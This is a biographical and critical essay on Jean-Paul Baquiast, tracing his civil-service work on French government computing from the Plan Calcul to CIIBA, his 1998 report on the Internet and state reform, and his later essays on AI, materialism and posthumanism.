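# Jean-Paul Baquiast: French civil servant and science and technology essayist

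## A civil servant in French government computing, from the 1960s to the mid-1990s

Jean-Paul Baquiast worked in the French senior civil service from the early 1960s into the 1990s and spent most of that time on how the state should use computers. Until 1995 he worked mainly through committees, whose decisions other people signed. He then turned to writing essays and publishing online about science and technology in his own name, notably through *Automates intelligents*, the review he founded with Christophe Jacquemin around 2000.

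The first half of Baquiast's career in government computing is harder to trace than the second. *La compatibilité des systèmes*, a 2007 study by the political scientist Pierre-Yves Baudot, reconstructs part of it from the archives of the Interior Ministry's computing commission. The officials' personnel files were still closed and Baudot had not interviewed the people concerned, so Baquiast appears in the study mostly as a participant in meetings.

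### Training, and a post at the finance ministry

Many senior French officials train at the École nationale d'administration (ENA), the state's postgraduate school for administrators. They enter by competitive examination and on leaving join a ministry or a corps, a permanent body of officials of the same kind. They still belong to it while on loan elsewhere, so an official can spend years at a new agency and go back when the agency closes. Joining a new agency is therefore less risky than it sounds.

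Baquiast attended ENA from 1960 to 1962. He already held a postgraduate diploma in public law and the diploma of the Institut d'études politiques in Paris, where Henry Puget supervised his thesis on the United States Department of Agriculture. His first article, published in the *Revue administrative* in 1954, dealt with the rules governing staff in an American federal department.

Baudot then places him at the finance ministry in 1962 as a contrôleur d'État, an official who supervises the finances of public bodies on the ministry's behalf. Baquiast still used this title in 1998, when he signed a report to the government on the Internet. His training was in law and administration, including how another country ran a large department, and none of it was technical.

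### The Plan Calcul

In 1966 Baquiast became deputy for administrative questions at the Délégation à l'informatique, the office that ran the Plan Calcul. He is listed in the minutes as a chargé de mission, an official who is given a specific assignment but does not run a department.

The Plan Calcul was the French government's programme to build a national computer industry. IBM dominated the world market and in 1964 had brought out its 360 series, which let customers move their programs from a smaller model to a larger one. In the same year the American company General Electric bought Bull, the leading French manufacturer. De Gaulle's government launched the plan in July 1966, excluded Bull, and had two smaller firms merge into a new national manufacturer, CII. It set up the Délégation in October, at first under the Prime Minister and from 1969 under the Ministry of Industry. Robert Galley,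 an engineer from the nuclear programme, was the Délégation's first head.

A new computer maker has to pay for research and a sales network before it has many customers, and the state could supply those customers. Baudot's later paper, *La formation de l'administrateur français à l'informatique au début des années 1960*, describes the administration as a "captive market" that was to absorb CII's costs of entry. Ministries were therefore told both to computerise and to buy French.

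Galley also argued for computers on administrative grounds. Speaking to officials at Clermont-Ferrand in December 1967, he pointed out that the same facts about a person were kept in several files under different reference numbers. With a single set of data, offices could stop repeatedly asking people for the same information, and the administration would look less slow.

The two instructions conflicted as soon as a local office had to choose a machine. The prefectures, the central state's offices in each département, often found CII expensive and far away. In Alsace, a study for the local council put CII's offer 50 per cent above the lowest bid, a figure that the Interior Ministry's commission disputed. The prefecture there also worried about maintenance, since CII had no branch in Strasbourg. IBM and CII machines used different versions of the programming language COBOL, so changing supplier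 meant converting the programs.

At a meeting on 14 May 1969 about the Moselle prefecture, Baquiast proposed that the Délégation make French equipment easier to accept by subsidising prefectures that chose CII and sending them travelling teams of analysts and programmers. By June 1971 the prefecture at Metz, the chief town of the Moselle, had a CII machine on order, though there is no evidence that the order was connected to the help he proposed. Although the commission preferred French equipment, at the same June session it let the Marseille prefecture, which had held out, have an IBM, because insisting on CII would have delayed the prefecture further.

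Baquiast wrote in 1988 that he and other finance ministry officials had quickly balanced the plan's industrial purpose with a concern to modernise the administration. Baudot accepts this and uses it against historians who explain the whole plan by its engineers' taste for technology. But Baquiast had a stake in this account, and the Moselle proposal shows that he served the industrial purpose too.

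### Coordinating ministries that did not have to obey

"Interministerial coordination" is the French term for the bodies and rules meant to make separate ministries follow a common policy. In computing, it began with a circular of 7 December 1967, in which Prime Minister Georges Pompidou told every ministry to set up a commission to examine its computer projects. The Délégation had a seat on each commission.

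The powers of such a commission were open to dispute from the start. The first draft for the Interior Ministry put its commission in charge of the ministry's computing policy. An inspector objected, and in the final wording the commission merely "gives its opinion". It had more influence over equipment, because a specialised group within the state's central procurement commission had to approve computer purchases for the central administration, and a representative of that group attended its meetings. Local politicians could be blunter than ministries. When the commission wanted the départements of Burgundy to share a system, François Mitterrand, then president of the Nièvre council, refused outright, and the Nièvre planned its own studies and computer.

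In September 1970 the government created by decree an interministerial commission on computing, above the ministries' own commissions. The head of the Délégation chaired it, and its members included the chairs of the ministries' commissions and the directors of the budget, of the statistics institute and of telecommunications. The officials who planned it specified that ministries would present their equipment programmes to one another and perhaps adjust them, but that the commission would take no decisions and would not be another body giving opinions on purchases. Baquiast nevertheless remembered it in 1988 as the place where real coordination happened and where the first rational policy took shape. Both descriptions can be true, because a ministry could ignore the commission's view but had to explain itself in front of the budget director.

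In January 1969, Baquiast dealt with a small dispute over the work of study groups in Lille, Toulouse and Clermont-Ferrand, which the Délégation and the Interior Ministry had helped set up to find out what computers could do for prefects. The Lille group had been given the question of how a planned national file of persons would keep track of changes of address. Thiebault, the technical director of the Paris police prefecture, protested that giving a problem to one pilot group should not stop the others from offering a solution. Baquiast replied that each group should keep a permanent core responsible for analysis, but that the groups should exchange information to avoid scattering their efforts. He then named Hennequin, a professor at the science faculty in Clermont-Ferrand, as the regional group's correspondent with Thiebault. This left existing tasks in place and opened a channel between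 two groups that might otherwise have worked without knowing what the other was doing.

### Colonel Guichard's article

The same way of working explains a minor episode that Baudot found in the archives. At a meeting of a permanent ministerial committee on computing on 24 September 1971, Baquiast handed out an article from the *Revue de la Défense nationale* by an army colonel, Jean Guichard. Its title translates as "For a modern management of supplies".

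Military stores were no concern of this committee, but Guichard's reasoning carried over. Each service that acquires a computer, he argued, will use it to solve its own problems in its own way. The computer then hardens the divisions that were there before, because a filing system built for one office's needs cannot exchange data with a neighbour's. Guichard called these computing barriers the most formidable partitions of all, and expected separate systems to prove incompatible. At the head of the article he had put a line from the story of Babel in Genesis, about a people who speak one language and for whom no plan will be impossible. (In Genesis it is God who says this, just before confusing their speech, so it suits a warning at least as well as a promise.)

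The article was useful to an official in Baquiast's position. The Délégation could not order a ministry to adopt another's codes, but it could put an argument for common codes in front of the people who were about to approve equipment. The argument had more weight coming from an officer who managed supplies than from the office whose job was to coordinate everyone. The officer was also independent of the Délégation, since the armed forces were among the administrations that had their own claim to lead government computing. Baudot's account of the meeting ends with the article's distribution, and whether the article changed anyone's mind is unknown.

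Baquiast certainly held this idea. In his 1988 recollections, he wrote that standard identifiers for people, firms, land and buildings were essential before government could make the best use of computers. Pierre Germain, who chaired the Interior Ministry's commission, had made much the same case in 1969, arguing that specialised files could come first as long as they could later be joined to a common trunk.

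Baquiast was less consistent about who would control a common system. In a 1969 paper for the Institut français des sciences administratives, he held that computing does exactly what one wants if the system is designed for it, and that a system could be built to place decisions at the centre or far from it. Yet in April of that year he had told a meeting that serving the public through terminals might well lead to a concentration of computing. The two remarks are compatible if the paper describes what was possible and the April remark what was likely, but anyone who accepted only the paper's claim would have missed the danger of centralisation. The hardware of the time favoured large shared systems, and local authorities that supplied data to them had reason to wonder what they would get back. By March 1970 he was saying that computing should bring automated information to the people who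 take decisions, by a method still to be defined.

### How an administrator became a computing expert

Germain said in 1971 that the administration was starting from zero in senior computing staff. French universities had created their first master's-level degrees in computing only around 1967, and few students at the new technical institutes chose the civil service. To get programmers, the Rhône prefecture hired self-taught people from outside and retrained the staff of its punched-card workshop.

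Baudot argues that, in these conditions, officials became experts by sitting on commissions. Baquiast attended every meeting of both the interministerial commission and the Interior Ministry's, while the prefects' representatives came only once, to defend their own project. Someone who attended regularly heard about all the projects and could soon tell newcomers what others had already tried. In January 1971, when the Nord prefecture proposed a study of how to computerise state employees' pay, Noël Aucagne of the finance ministry pointed out that a consulting firm had already done a similar study and that Strasbourg had been running the task on a computer for two years.

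These officials knew more about administration than about machines. According to Baudot, calling them *informaticiens* meant that they wanted to reform the administration with computers, not necessarily that they could program one. Specialists did the programming. They often came from private consultancies such as SEMA, whose reach into the Interior Ministry and the local authorities alarmed one of the Délégation's own staff. The administrators could still steer methods from one office to another.

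They gained it at the expense of an older group of reformers. Since the 1940s, "organisation and methods" offices had been trying to improve ministries gradually from within, and they had supervised the punched-card machines. The central administrations had 27 such offices in 1964. Baquiast recalled that the computing officials quickly formed "commandos", eager to stand apart from everyone else, while many of the organisers kept away from computers and so permanently lost their importance. On the organisers' side, Henry-Louis Baratin, who wrote a manual on their work, complained that too little was being done to train specialists who would not put means before ends.

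Baudot goes further and concludes that the officials on these commissions, much more than computer scientists or IBM, built up the "computing illusion" of the period because it strengthened their position within the state. The first part of this claim is persuasive in Baquiast's case, since all the publications Baudot lists for him after the 1954 article concern computing in government, and the subject plainly made his career. The claim about motive is weaker, because committee minutes seldom show why a man held an idea, even when they show what he gained from it, and Baudot himself calls the evidence on careers incomplete.

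Some of the optimism was quite specific. Baquiast predicted in 1969 that by 1972 or 1975 computers would handle the state's mass processing of payrolls and registers, at least in its local services. The disappointment that soon followed was mostly about the more ambitious data banks meant to help prefects make decisions. Germain and a colleague, André Martin, admitted in 1973 that these took much longer and cost much more than people had believed five or six years earlier.

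### From the Délégation to CIIBA

The government abolished the Délégation in October 1974, after the election of Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, and the Plan Calcul ended the following year. Galley, the Délégation's first head, had left for Parliament and ministerial office in 1968. His successor, Maurice Allègre, returned to the oil sector, where he had trained. Baquiast stayed in computing, which Baudot attributes partly to a difference in generation, since Galley and Allègre were already established in other fields while Baquiast's reputation rested on computing. Baudot's summary of Baquiast's career lists no post between 1974 and 1984.

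That year the government created an interministerial committee for computing and office automation in the administration, CIIBA, attached to the Prime Minister. Baquiast was its secretary general from its creation until its abolition in 1995. Baudot describes it as a repeat of the Délégation without the duty to support a French computer industry. The committee could therefore recommend a machine regardless of who made it, which removed the conflict that had complicated the Moselle and Marseille decisions.

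In 1988 Baquiast explained why such a body was needed. Technology could modernise the administration, he wrote, only if three powers worked together: the large ministries that used it, the budget directorate, and the technical ministries, meaning industry and telecommunications. Left to themselves they neutralised one another, so the Prime Minister had to stand above them. He complained that it had taken ten years to learn this from the Délégation's fate. His theory justified the committee he was running, but the Délégation's history partly supports it. The Délégation lost its place under the Prime Minister in 1969 and fell in 1974, after siding with a European computer alliance against the Minister of Industry, to whom it by then reported.

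Proximity to the Prime Minister gave CIIBA standing, but it is less clear that it gave the committee any power to overrule a ministry. Baquiast himself said its task was to "watch over" modernisation. The government spoke of encouragement in these years. When the deputy Michel Pelchat (1988) put a written question on the administration, the civil service ministry replied that its role would essentially be to coordinate initiatives, promote innovations and support good projects. Such a policy did little to stop a ministry from going its own way. Baquiast seems to have thought the weak point was inside the ministries. In the journal *Futuribles* in September 1988, he proposed replacing their computing commissions, which dated from Pompidou's circular, with design offices placed directly under each minister and able to draw on the resources of the various directorates. The commissions had mostly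 judged other people's plans, and he wanted to give the work to people who could carry it out.

The post also led him to write, with Robert Ganne, *La France dans la bataille des technologies de l'intelligence*, a report for the government on the technological and strategic stakes and on policy for coordinating ministries, which the state publishing house released in 1985. From 1987 he published in international public administration journals, and in 1989 he worked with the Dutch scholars Ignace Snellen and Wim van de Donk on a book about expert systems, programs that apply the rules of a specialised field to individual cases. That year he also became vice-president of a commission that coordinated legal information. When CIIBA closed in 1995, Baquiast had spent nearly three decades urging ministries to share their information, though the known record has one gap. He soon took the argument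 to the public through a website, Admiroutes.

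## The Internet and the reform of the state, 1995 to 2001

### Admiroutes and the 1997 article

Admiroutes was an association that ran a website on modernising public services through the Internet. Its founding date is uncertain, but by the spring of 1998 it had a webmaster, Anne Bedel. It was one of a handful of associations whose sites and mailing lists let officials and members of the public discuss how the administration worked. French civil servants have a duty of reserve, which limits what they may say in public, so it was a little bold of them to take part. In his June 1998 report to the government, *Rapport sur l'impact des nouvelles technologies de l'information et de la communication*, Baquiast called these "off" sites and asked the state to encourage more of them. He also suggested giving some of the associations semi-official standing, which seems hard to reconcile with their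 being "off".

The year before, in *Les inforoutes et les administrations publiques*, Baquiast (1997) had predicted that "information highways" would redefine relations between the administration, businesses and citizens. He expected networks to change what people ask of the state as much as its means of responding. In training, for example, he foresaw a new division of roles in advising people, setting up programmes and teaching. He added that only the parts of society already moving in this direction would notice the difference.

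The article's subtitle refers to "a systemic or organicist approach". A systemic approach treats an organisation as a set of interacting parts, so changing one affects the others. An organicist approach compares the organisation to a living body. The journal's English title for the article kept only "systemic", and the training example requires only the systemic approach. The comparison with living things became important only in his later essays.

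The article appeared in *Administration et nouvelles technologies de l'information* (1997), an issue of the *Revue française d'administration publique* made up of conference papers comparing France and Québec. Another contributor, Jean-Claude Rondeau, discussed the same three-way relationship between state, citizens and firms, so the idea was not unique to Baquiast. Paul-André Comeau argued that the state should not look into the core of people's private lives, and Herbert Maisl that wider access to official information can threaten privacy as well as serve liberty. Baquiast had more reason than most to address privacy, because in 1988 he had called for standard identifiers for people, which make it easier to join files together. His 1998 report does not discuss the protection of personal data. He had left Internet law and security to other working groups, which explains the omission but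 does not fully excuse it.

### A report for Émile Zuccarelli

By then the Internet had become a government concern. In *L'Internet*, a 1997 report to the Prime Minister, the deputy Patrice Martin-Lalande had listed more than a hundred proposals for helping France catch up. He cited a count of 7,000 websites in French and 175,000 in English. He wanted a network linking government offices, more places where the public could go online, and a way for firms to complete their administrative formalities over the Internet from January 1999.

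Lionel Jospin, who became Prime Minister that June, took up the subject in a speech at Hourtin in August. In January 1998 his government published PAGSI, its action programme to bring France into the "information society". The programme required administrations to put essential public data online, give every office an Internet address, spread email and internal networks, train their staff and replace paper procedures.

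Baquiast wrote his report for Émile Zuccarelli, the minister for the civil service and state reform. He treated the PAGSI measures as settled and asked whether officials could carry them out properly while working as they always had. Many of the people he met were both enthusiastic and sceptical. They told him his report would be put on the Internet with all the others and barely read, because the government would not find the money and the habits of French offices were the opposite of those on the Internet.

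He tried to prepare it in the way he recommended. An online forum moderated by a student, Christophe Blèret, collected opinions. The result was a hypertext in three parts: his own analysis, the proposals, and a "bank of ideas" from individuals and companies, some of whom, he conceded, were partly advertising. Each proposal had its own page, which readers could reach through the Prime Minister's site or Admiroutes. He was scathing about the usual methods, especially the consultant who spends six months interviewing people "a bit by feel" and three more collating their remarks for a study that no decision-maker reads. It is hard to tell how far the forum altered his conclusions, since he presented the analysis as personal. A later government mission on electronic administration also opened a forum, this time on an official site.

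### Four convergences

In telecommunications, "convergence" meant that digital technology allowed cable, radio and satellite networks all to carry voice, text and pictures. Baquiast expected this throughout the developed world within three years. He then applied the word to actors, cultures and timescales, and most of his argument depends on this broader use.

He reasoned that once everyone was on the same networks, French officials would work with foreign counterparts, local councils, small firms and volunteers, and governments would have to redraw legal boundaries to suit. Officials' habits would also come under pressure. He respected the civil service's traditional values, such as legality and equal treatment, but thought they had hardened into closed departments and hoarded information, whereas people who work on networks share information and take the initiative. The last of the four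 changes was in time. The steps of public action, from finding out to deciding and correcting, were, he thought, getting shorter and starting to overlap. He described an administration that laboriously reorganises its offices and then finds that the Internet has made the new structure obsolete and the old one sensible again.

Some people on the left took "convergence" to mean the end of the national state. Baquiast agreed that large international companies were on the offensive, but he thought no society could do without a public authority to keep order and redistribute wealth. He concluded that the state had to change quickly to survive, or the public would lose patience with the civil service's privileges and reject the whole administration.

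The first convergence concerns equipment, and the other three do not follow from it as easily as the shared word suggests. The government was more careful than Baquiast. In *Question écrite n° 18189*, the deputy Léonce Deprez asked the culture ministry how the new technologies would affect the state. The ministry's answer of October 1998 restated the French position on a European Commission paper about convergence, which was that networks had largely converged but services much less clearly. If so, working habits had surely converged even less. Baquiast had once distributed a 1971 article by Colonel Guichard that undermined his own case by warning that computers harden the divisions they find. He could have replied that Guichard's machines could not exchange data, whereas machines using Internet standards can. That is a good reply, but it removes only the technical barrier, since offices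 must still want to share their data.

Baquiast's boldest claims were about Europe. Partly thanks to networks, he wrote, "we are at the dawn" of a United States of Europe, in which a member state's administration would be a regional one within a federation. He admitted that the treaties blocked most joint administrative work, and complained that subsidiarity, the principle that the Union should act only where its members cannot do the job well enough themselves, had become an excuse for not working together. He proposed starting with small demonstrations, such as a website showing pollution in the Rhine basin, so that citizens would see what was possible and demand more. This might well build support, although it would not give anyone the power to stop the pollution. His federal forecast looked more plausible then than it does in retrospect because the euro was only months away, but governments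 had created the euro by treaty, and networks had little to do with it.

### Machines, money and email

None of this could happen while officials lacked computers. Central offices were mostly well supplied, but Baquiast estimated that the poorer local services had about one modern computer for every 10 to 15 staff, usually with no Internet connection, though nobody had exact figures. He wanted ministries to equip every official within three years, which would cost at least 1 to 3 billion francs a year (roughly 150 to 460 million euros) for two or three years, excluding schools.

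Baquiast put the price of equipping 100 people from scratch at 1.8 to 2 million francs, but the items in his own footnote (hardware and cabling, software, a server and security) come to about 2.7 million. The most expensive version of his plan, nine billion francs over three years, would have equipped 450,000 to 500,000 people at his stated price, but only about 336,000 at the footnote's price. The cheapest version would have covered roughly 100,000 even at the lower price. Whether either version was enough depended on how many officials still needed a machine, and he asked for a proper study to find out. He was franker than most about the expense, remarking that it would have been politically correct to keep quiet about it.

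He asked for "absolute priority" to be given to connecting the ministries' mail systems, to a shared directory and to electronic signatures, so that officials could write to colleagues in other ministries, find their addresses and have some assurance of who was writing. Ministries could buy from different suppliers provided that the products followed the Internet standards SMTP, which passes messages between mail servers, and LDAP, which lets programs look people up in a directory.

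Writing the specifications would take two to six months. A trial of a year to 18 months would follow in one or more départements, with several hundred workstations if possible, because he was tired of pilot projects involving a few dozen. General use would come in 2001 or 2002. He wanted the trial to have its own budget, since work on the euro and the year 2000 problem would otherwise take up the money and the programmers. He also asked the government to protect computing budgets in general, which it sometimes cut or froze mid-year by as much as 30 per cent.

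He also proposed trying out free software, including the Linux operating system, to save money and depend less on suppliers. He did not want to abandon commercial software, and he admitted that the savings would take time and skill. In the Plan Calcul he had helped persuade prefectures to buy from a French manufacturer, but he now recommended open standards and cared little about the maker's nationality.

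### Field offices and the centre

Baquiast thought that central planning had made sense for traditional government computing, which was expensive and slow to change. But he expected the Internet to reach every desk, and he thought no committee could keep up with it. He wanted central administrations to encourage local initiatives and mostly stop deciding on their behalf. An office with no equipment might start with a single connected computer and someone to answer a few emails. Colleagues and the public would get used to it, the service would grow, and the centre would step in when that growth made it necessary. He preferred "micro-projects", suggesting limits of about 2 million francs and 18 months each.

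Baquiast had sat on interministerial commissions and run CIIBA, but he now wanted the government to repeal needless restrictions and to take the Internet away from coordinating bodies that only caused delay. Two of his targets, the commissions on administrative documentation and on printing equipment, dated from when offices worked on paper. He also predicted "a revenge" for the organisation and methods offices that the computing officials had pushed aside. He now thought the old organisers had been right that someone had to study how people actually worked.

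The state had recently relied on local initiative, with uneven results. In 1989 Prime Minister Michel Rocard had invited offices to draw up "service projects" and, if they wished, to negotiate more freedom over their budgets as "centres of responsibility". Petiteville, in *L'administration française en « modernisation » à travers quatre chantiers de réforme*, counts more than 700 projects and 207 centres by 1994. But 94 of the centres were local directorates of the Equipment ministry, which was used to technical change, had already tried management reforms and was trusted by budget officials. Ministries without those advantages did much less. Baquiast's method risked the same unevenness, because he wanted machines to go first to offices with a project, and an office that had never seen the Internet would struggle to propose one. He hoped stronger ministries would help weaker ones, but admitted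 that such help had so far worked rather badly.

Nor did Baquiast fully trust local offices to act alone. He warned that if the government put off the Internet, staff would bring it in anyway, through "wild" purchases of incompatible equipment. Progress would also be slow unless ministers gave orders, checked the results and used the tools themselves. He therefore asked for a programme called "Administration 1998–2001", led personally by the Prime Minister and supported by a small temporary team of experts. These demands are compatible if the central government sets standards, funding and deadlines and lets local offices decide how to use the tools. That is the most sensible reading of the report, but Baquiast never stated this division so plainly, and a minister could have used the report to justify almost any degree of control.

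### An Internet solution for every problem

Near the beginning, Baquiast writes that every problem has a solution called communication and working together. He then replaces those words with "Internet" and concludes that every problem has an Internet solution, which only remains to be found. The argument depends on this substitution, but people can cooperate without the Internet and use the Internet without cooperating. Martin-Lalande had similarly asked whether information technology could supply part of the solution for each public project. Baquiast perhaps meant little more than this, and he later calls a closely related assumption "deliberately a little idealistic".

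Even the first half of the claim is doubtful on his own evidence. He describes professions that live off complicated procedures, and departments that refuse to publish what they produce. These people already have the means to communicate, but they gain from the present arrangement. He proposed putting budgets, purchases and subsidies online for citizens to see, and pointed out that the Internet had made cost, the old excuse, no longer valid. Publication can embarrass people into changing, but somebody with authority has to order it first.

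He also knew that networks offered fraudsters and organised crime a "fabulous" field, and that the methods for fighting them were still in their infancy. He wanted simpler formalities for honest firms, but did not want the simplification to help cheats. He had adopted the conclusions of Francis Lorentz's 1997 report on electronic commerce, though he found it a little timid. His treatment of staff surveillance was weaker. He wrote that new ways of working must not "appear" to be instruments for watching employees, and proposed that users and staff representatives evaluate them from the start. Such consultation is useful, but it does not settle what a manager may read, and a tool can appear harmless while recording a great deal.

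Baquiast worried most that the information society would exclude more people, because getting online was expensive. Martin-Lalande had put the price of a home computer at 8,000 to 12,000 francs, before the modem, subscription and telephone charges. Baquiast therefore wanted nearly free access for the unemployed, and local "tele-counters" where an ordinary member of staff would use the network on a visitor's behalf, if necessary from a bus. This was one of his soundest ideas, since only a third of French people had Internet access as late as September 2002, and a state that had simply moved its services online would have excluded most of the public.

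### What the government had done by the early 2000s

Some of what he asked for was already under way. In its answer to Deprez, the culture ministry reported 4,000 networked workstations. Three quarters of their users had taken up email, and they sent 12,000 messages a day, or about four each. Every ministry had at least one website, and the public could print more than a hundred official forms from home. But the culture ministry had opened its site in 1994, most of the rest came from PAGSI, and Baquiast's report was only four months old, so these figures are weak evidence of his influence.

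The Commissariat général du Plan, the state planning body, then set up the working group that he had expected to continue the discussion. In his introduction to the group's 2000 report, Lasserre, Chantepie and colleagues' *Vers une administration « à accès pluriel »*, the planning commissioner Jean-Michel Charpin judged that the administration had caught up with the private sector in computers, internal networks and Internet access. He credited both PAGSI and the technology's own momentum, and praised the staff's support for the change. But he asked whether this was enough to meet the expectations of citizens and economic and social groups. The three-year goal for equipment had therefore been realistic on the whole, although catching up with the private sector did not necessarily mean that every official was equipped.

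The record on his other priorities is patchier. A network called AdER came to link the ministries, and planners later considered extending it to the départements, which was close to what he had wanted for email. From October 1999, the government had state websites evaluated every year. It is unclear how far ministries had got with a common directory and electronic signatures.

No programme called "Administration 1998–2001" is known to have followed. Petiteville notes that in June 1998 Jospin instead asked each minister to prepare a multi-year modernisation plan. This suited Baquiast's view that ministers should be responsible for their own departments, but it lacked the single programme under the Prime Minister that he thought would coordinate them. By the early 2000s several bodies shared the work of reforming the state and spreading information technology within it, and official advisers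 were considering whether to merge them.

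## Automates intelligents, the books and the later online writing, from 2000

Around 2000, Baquiast and Christophe Jacquemin founded *Automates intelligents*, a French-language online review of artificial intelligence, robotics and science. Through the review, his focus shifted from the state's use of computers towards the research behind them, and he was soon working alongside specialists.

### Among the AI researchers

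By November 2001 Baquiast sat on the board of the Association française pour l'intelligence artificielle, the French society for AI research. Its bulletin, AFIA (2001), lists him on the board alongside computer scientists such as Michèle Sebag and Marc Schoenauer. That autumn he took over the bulletin's column on working groups from Patrick Gallinari. As an official in 1969, he had similarly urged the prefectures' study groups to tell one another what they were doing.

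The association's president, Bertrand Braunschweig, wanted to move news of French-language AI to its website, where it would be more up to date, but many researchers objected that they liked the bulletin on paper. The editors had thought of replacing its lists of other journals' contents with links, but found that readers often preferred to look through those on paper too. AI researchers evidently had their own habits, as did the French offices Baquiast had complained about in 1998. Jean-Paul Sansonnet, the new editor, called the preference for paper paradoxical and decided to bring the bulletin and the website together gradually.

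The bulletin was also short of material. Sansonnet wrote that the editors had to press colleagues for contributions throughout 2000 and 2001. He suggested covering the information society and how ordinary people deal with computer systems, and he invited freer, more personal pieces that were not conference or journal papers. An essayist from the civil service could contribute on those terms, though nothing indicates that Sansonnet had Baquiast in mind.

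The same issue reprinted an essay by Jacques Pitrat, an AI researcher and honorary member of the association, on whether to improve or abolish referees, the specialists who judge papers before publication. Under what Pitrat called a "conjunctive" rule, a referee rejects a paper that is bad on any important point, which is how one would want to secure a nuclear power station. Under a "disjunctive" rule, the referee accepts a paper that is good on one important point. Pitrat thought research needed the disjunctive rule because it depends on new ideas, but nearly all AI journals and conferences favoured the conjunctive one, so they printed many papers that had no serious faults but added little. Every journal its author tried had refused the article that had influenced Pitrat most in ten years.

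He found support in a 1994 letter by Robert Milne about a conference's programme committee. According to Milne, two or three paragraphs of context would have saved many of the rejected papers, while clear papers with small contributions got in. Pitrat hoped that electronic journals would take more risks, since the expense of printing encourages editors to refuse anything with a defect. He also imagined researchers putting all their papers on their own websites, without any selection, and specialists recommending their favourites on theirs.

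Pitrat's essay helps to show what an independent online review could and could not do, though there is no sign that Baquiast and Jacquemin took their plan from him. Once anyone can publish, readers need someone to choose and explain. Pitrat wanted specialists to do the choosing, with good reason, since a very original paper can look much like a crazy one. Baquiast was less equipped than a referee to tell them apart, but he was better placed to explain to outsiders why research mattered, having spent decades presenting technical questions to non-technical officials.

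Jacquemin joined him in the association. A later AFIA list, issued under Schoenauer's presidency, includes both men as committee members, as does another from 2005 or later, when Sebag was president. Their several years on the committee suggest that the researchers accepted them as colleagues of some kind. Their membership is weaker evidence of what the researchers thought of the review, since a society also needs members who will write and organise.

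The two founders also wrote for print. Structurae's *Jean-Paul Baquiast*, a bibliography in an engineering database, lists their joint article "La course aux calculateurs quantiques" ("The race for quantum computers"), published on 7 July 2004 in *Tracés*, a Swiss magazine for engineers and architects. Quantum computers, which use the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary machines can, then existed only as small laboratory devices. The title recalls Baquiast's 1985 report with Robert Ganne, which described France as being in a "battle" over the technologies of intelligence.

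### Materialism and posthumanism

In 2015 L'Harmattan in Paris published Baquiast's *Ce monde qui vient* ("This coming world"). According to its subtitle, the book covers science, materialism and posthumanism in the twenty-first century. The bookseller's entry has no summary, and the title alone is not enough to reconstruct the book's argument. This is the latest of his works dated in that entry and the other records above, which do not cover his earlier books of the period, his blogs or his political writing on Europe.

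Baquiast argued for what he called a "strong materialist principle". Materialism is the view that everything that exists is physical or depends on something physical, but without his own statement of the principle, one cannot say what "strong" adds. The answer matters because a scientist can look only for physical causes while leaving open whether anything else exists, and the success of that method does not prove the further claim that nothing else does.

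"Posthumanism" is an even less settled word. The cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter (2025) writes of a "posthumanisation" in which human beings, or at least some of them, and the world in general are becoming posthuman. His first example is that human evolution has never stopped, so our species cannot be the summit or final purpose of evolution. One can accept this without sharing the transhumanist hope of using technology to extend human abilities and lifespans well beyond their present limits.

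The technological singularity is a different idea. Leroux and Larivée, in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, describe it as a hypothetical future in which artificial intelligence suddenly leaps past human intelligence. This is a forecast, and a person may believe it and dread it. Baquiast's subtitle therefore does not make him a transhumanist or a believer in the singularity, although it could easily give the impression that he was both.

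### Anthropotechnical systems

Baquiast described the relation between people and machines with his own term, "anthropotechnical system", by which he meant humans and their technologies evolving together as one unit. He thought that these systems compete and that no one fully controls them.

His years in government computing offer a good example, whether or not he used it himself. An office's staff learn to think in terms of the files on its computer, and the next computer must be able to read the same files, so after ten years the office and its machines are hard to separate. This can create the barriers between offices that Colonel Guichard had warned of, even if nobody intends them.

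But the idea fits the opposite outcome equally well. In 1998 Baquiast expected the Internet to break down the divisions between offices. If it did, one could say that people and networks had evolved together, and if the divisions survived, that the old systems had competed successfully. An account that fits both results may be a useful description, but it doesn't help a minister decide what to buy. Biologists can do better with natural selection because they can often identify what an organism inherits and count its descendants. It is much less clear what a ministry and its computers pass on, or what would count as a descendant.

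The word "fully" makes the claim about control safe but rather uninformative, because no one fully controls a large organisation, with or without computers. Some control can remain, however. In 1971 the Interior Ministry's commission could not make French computers attractive to the prefectures, but it could decide whether Marseille got its IBM computer.
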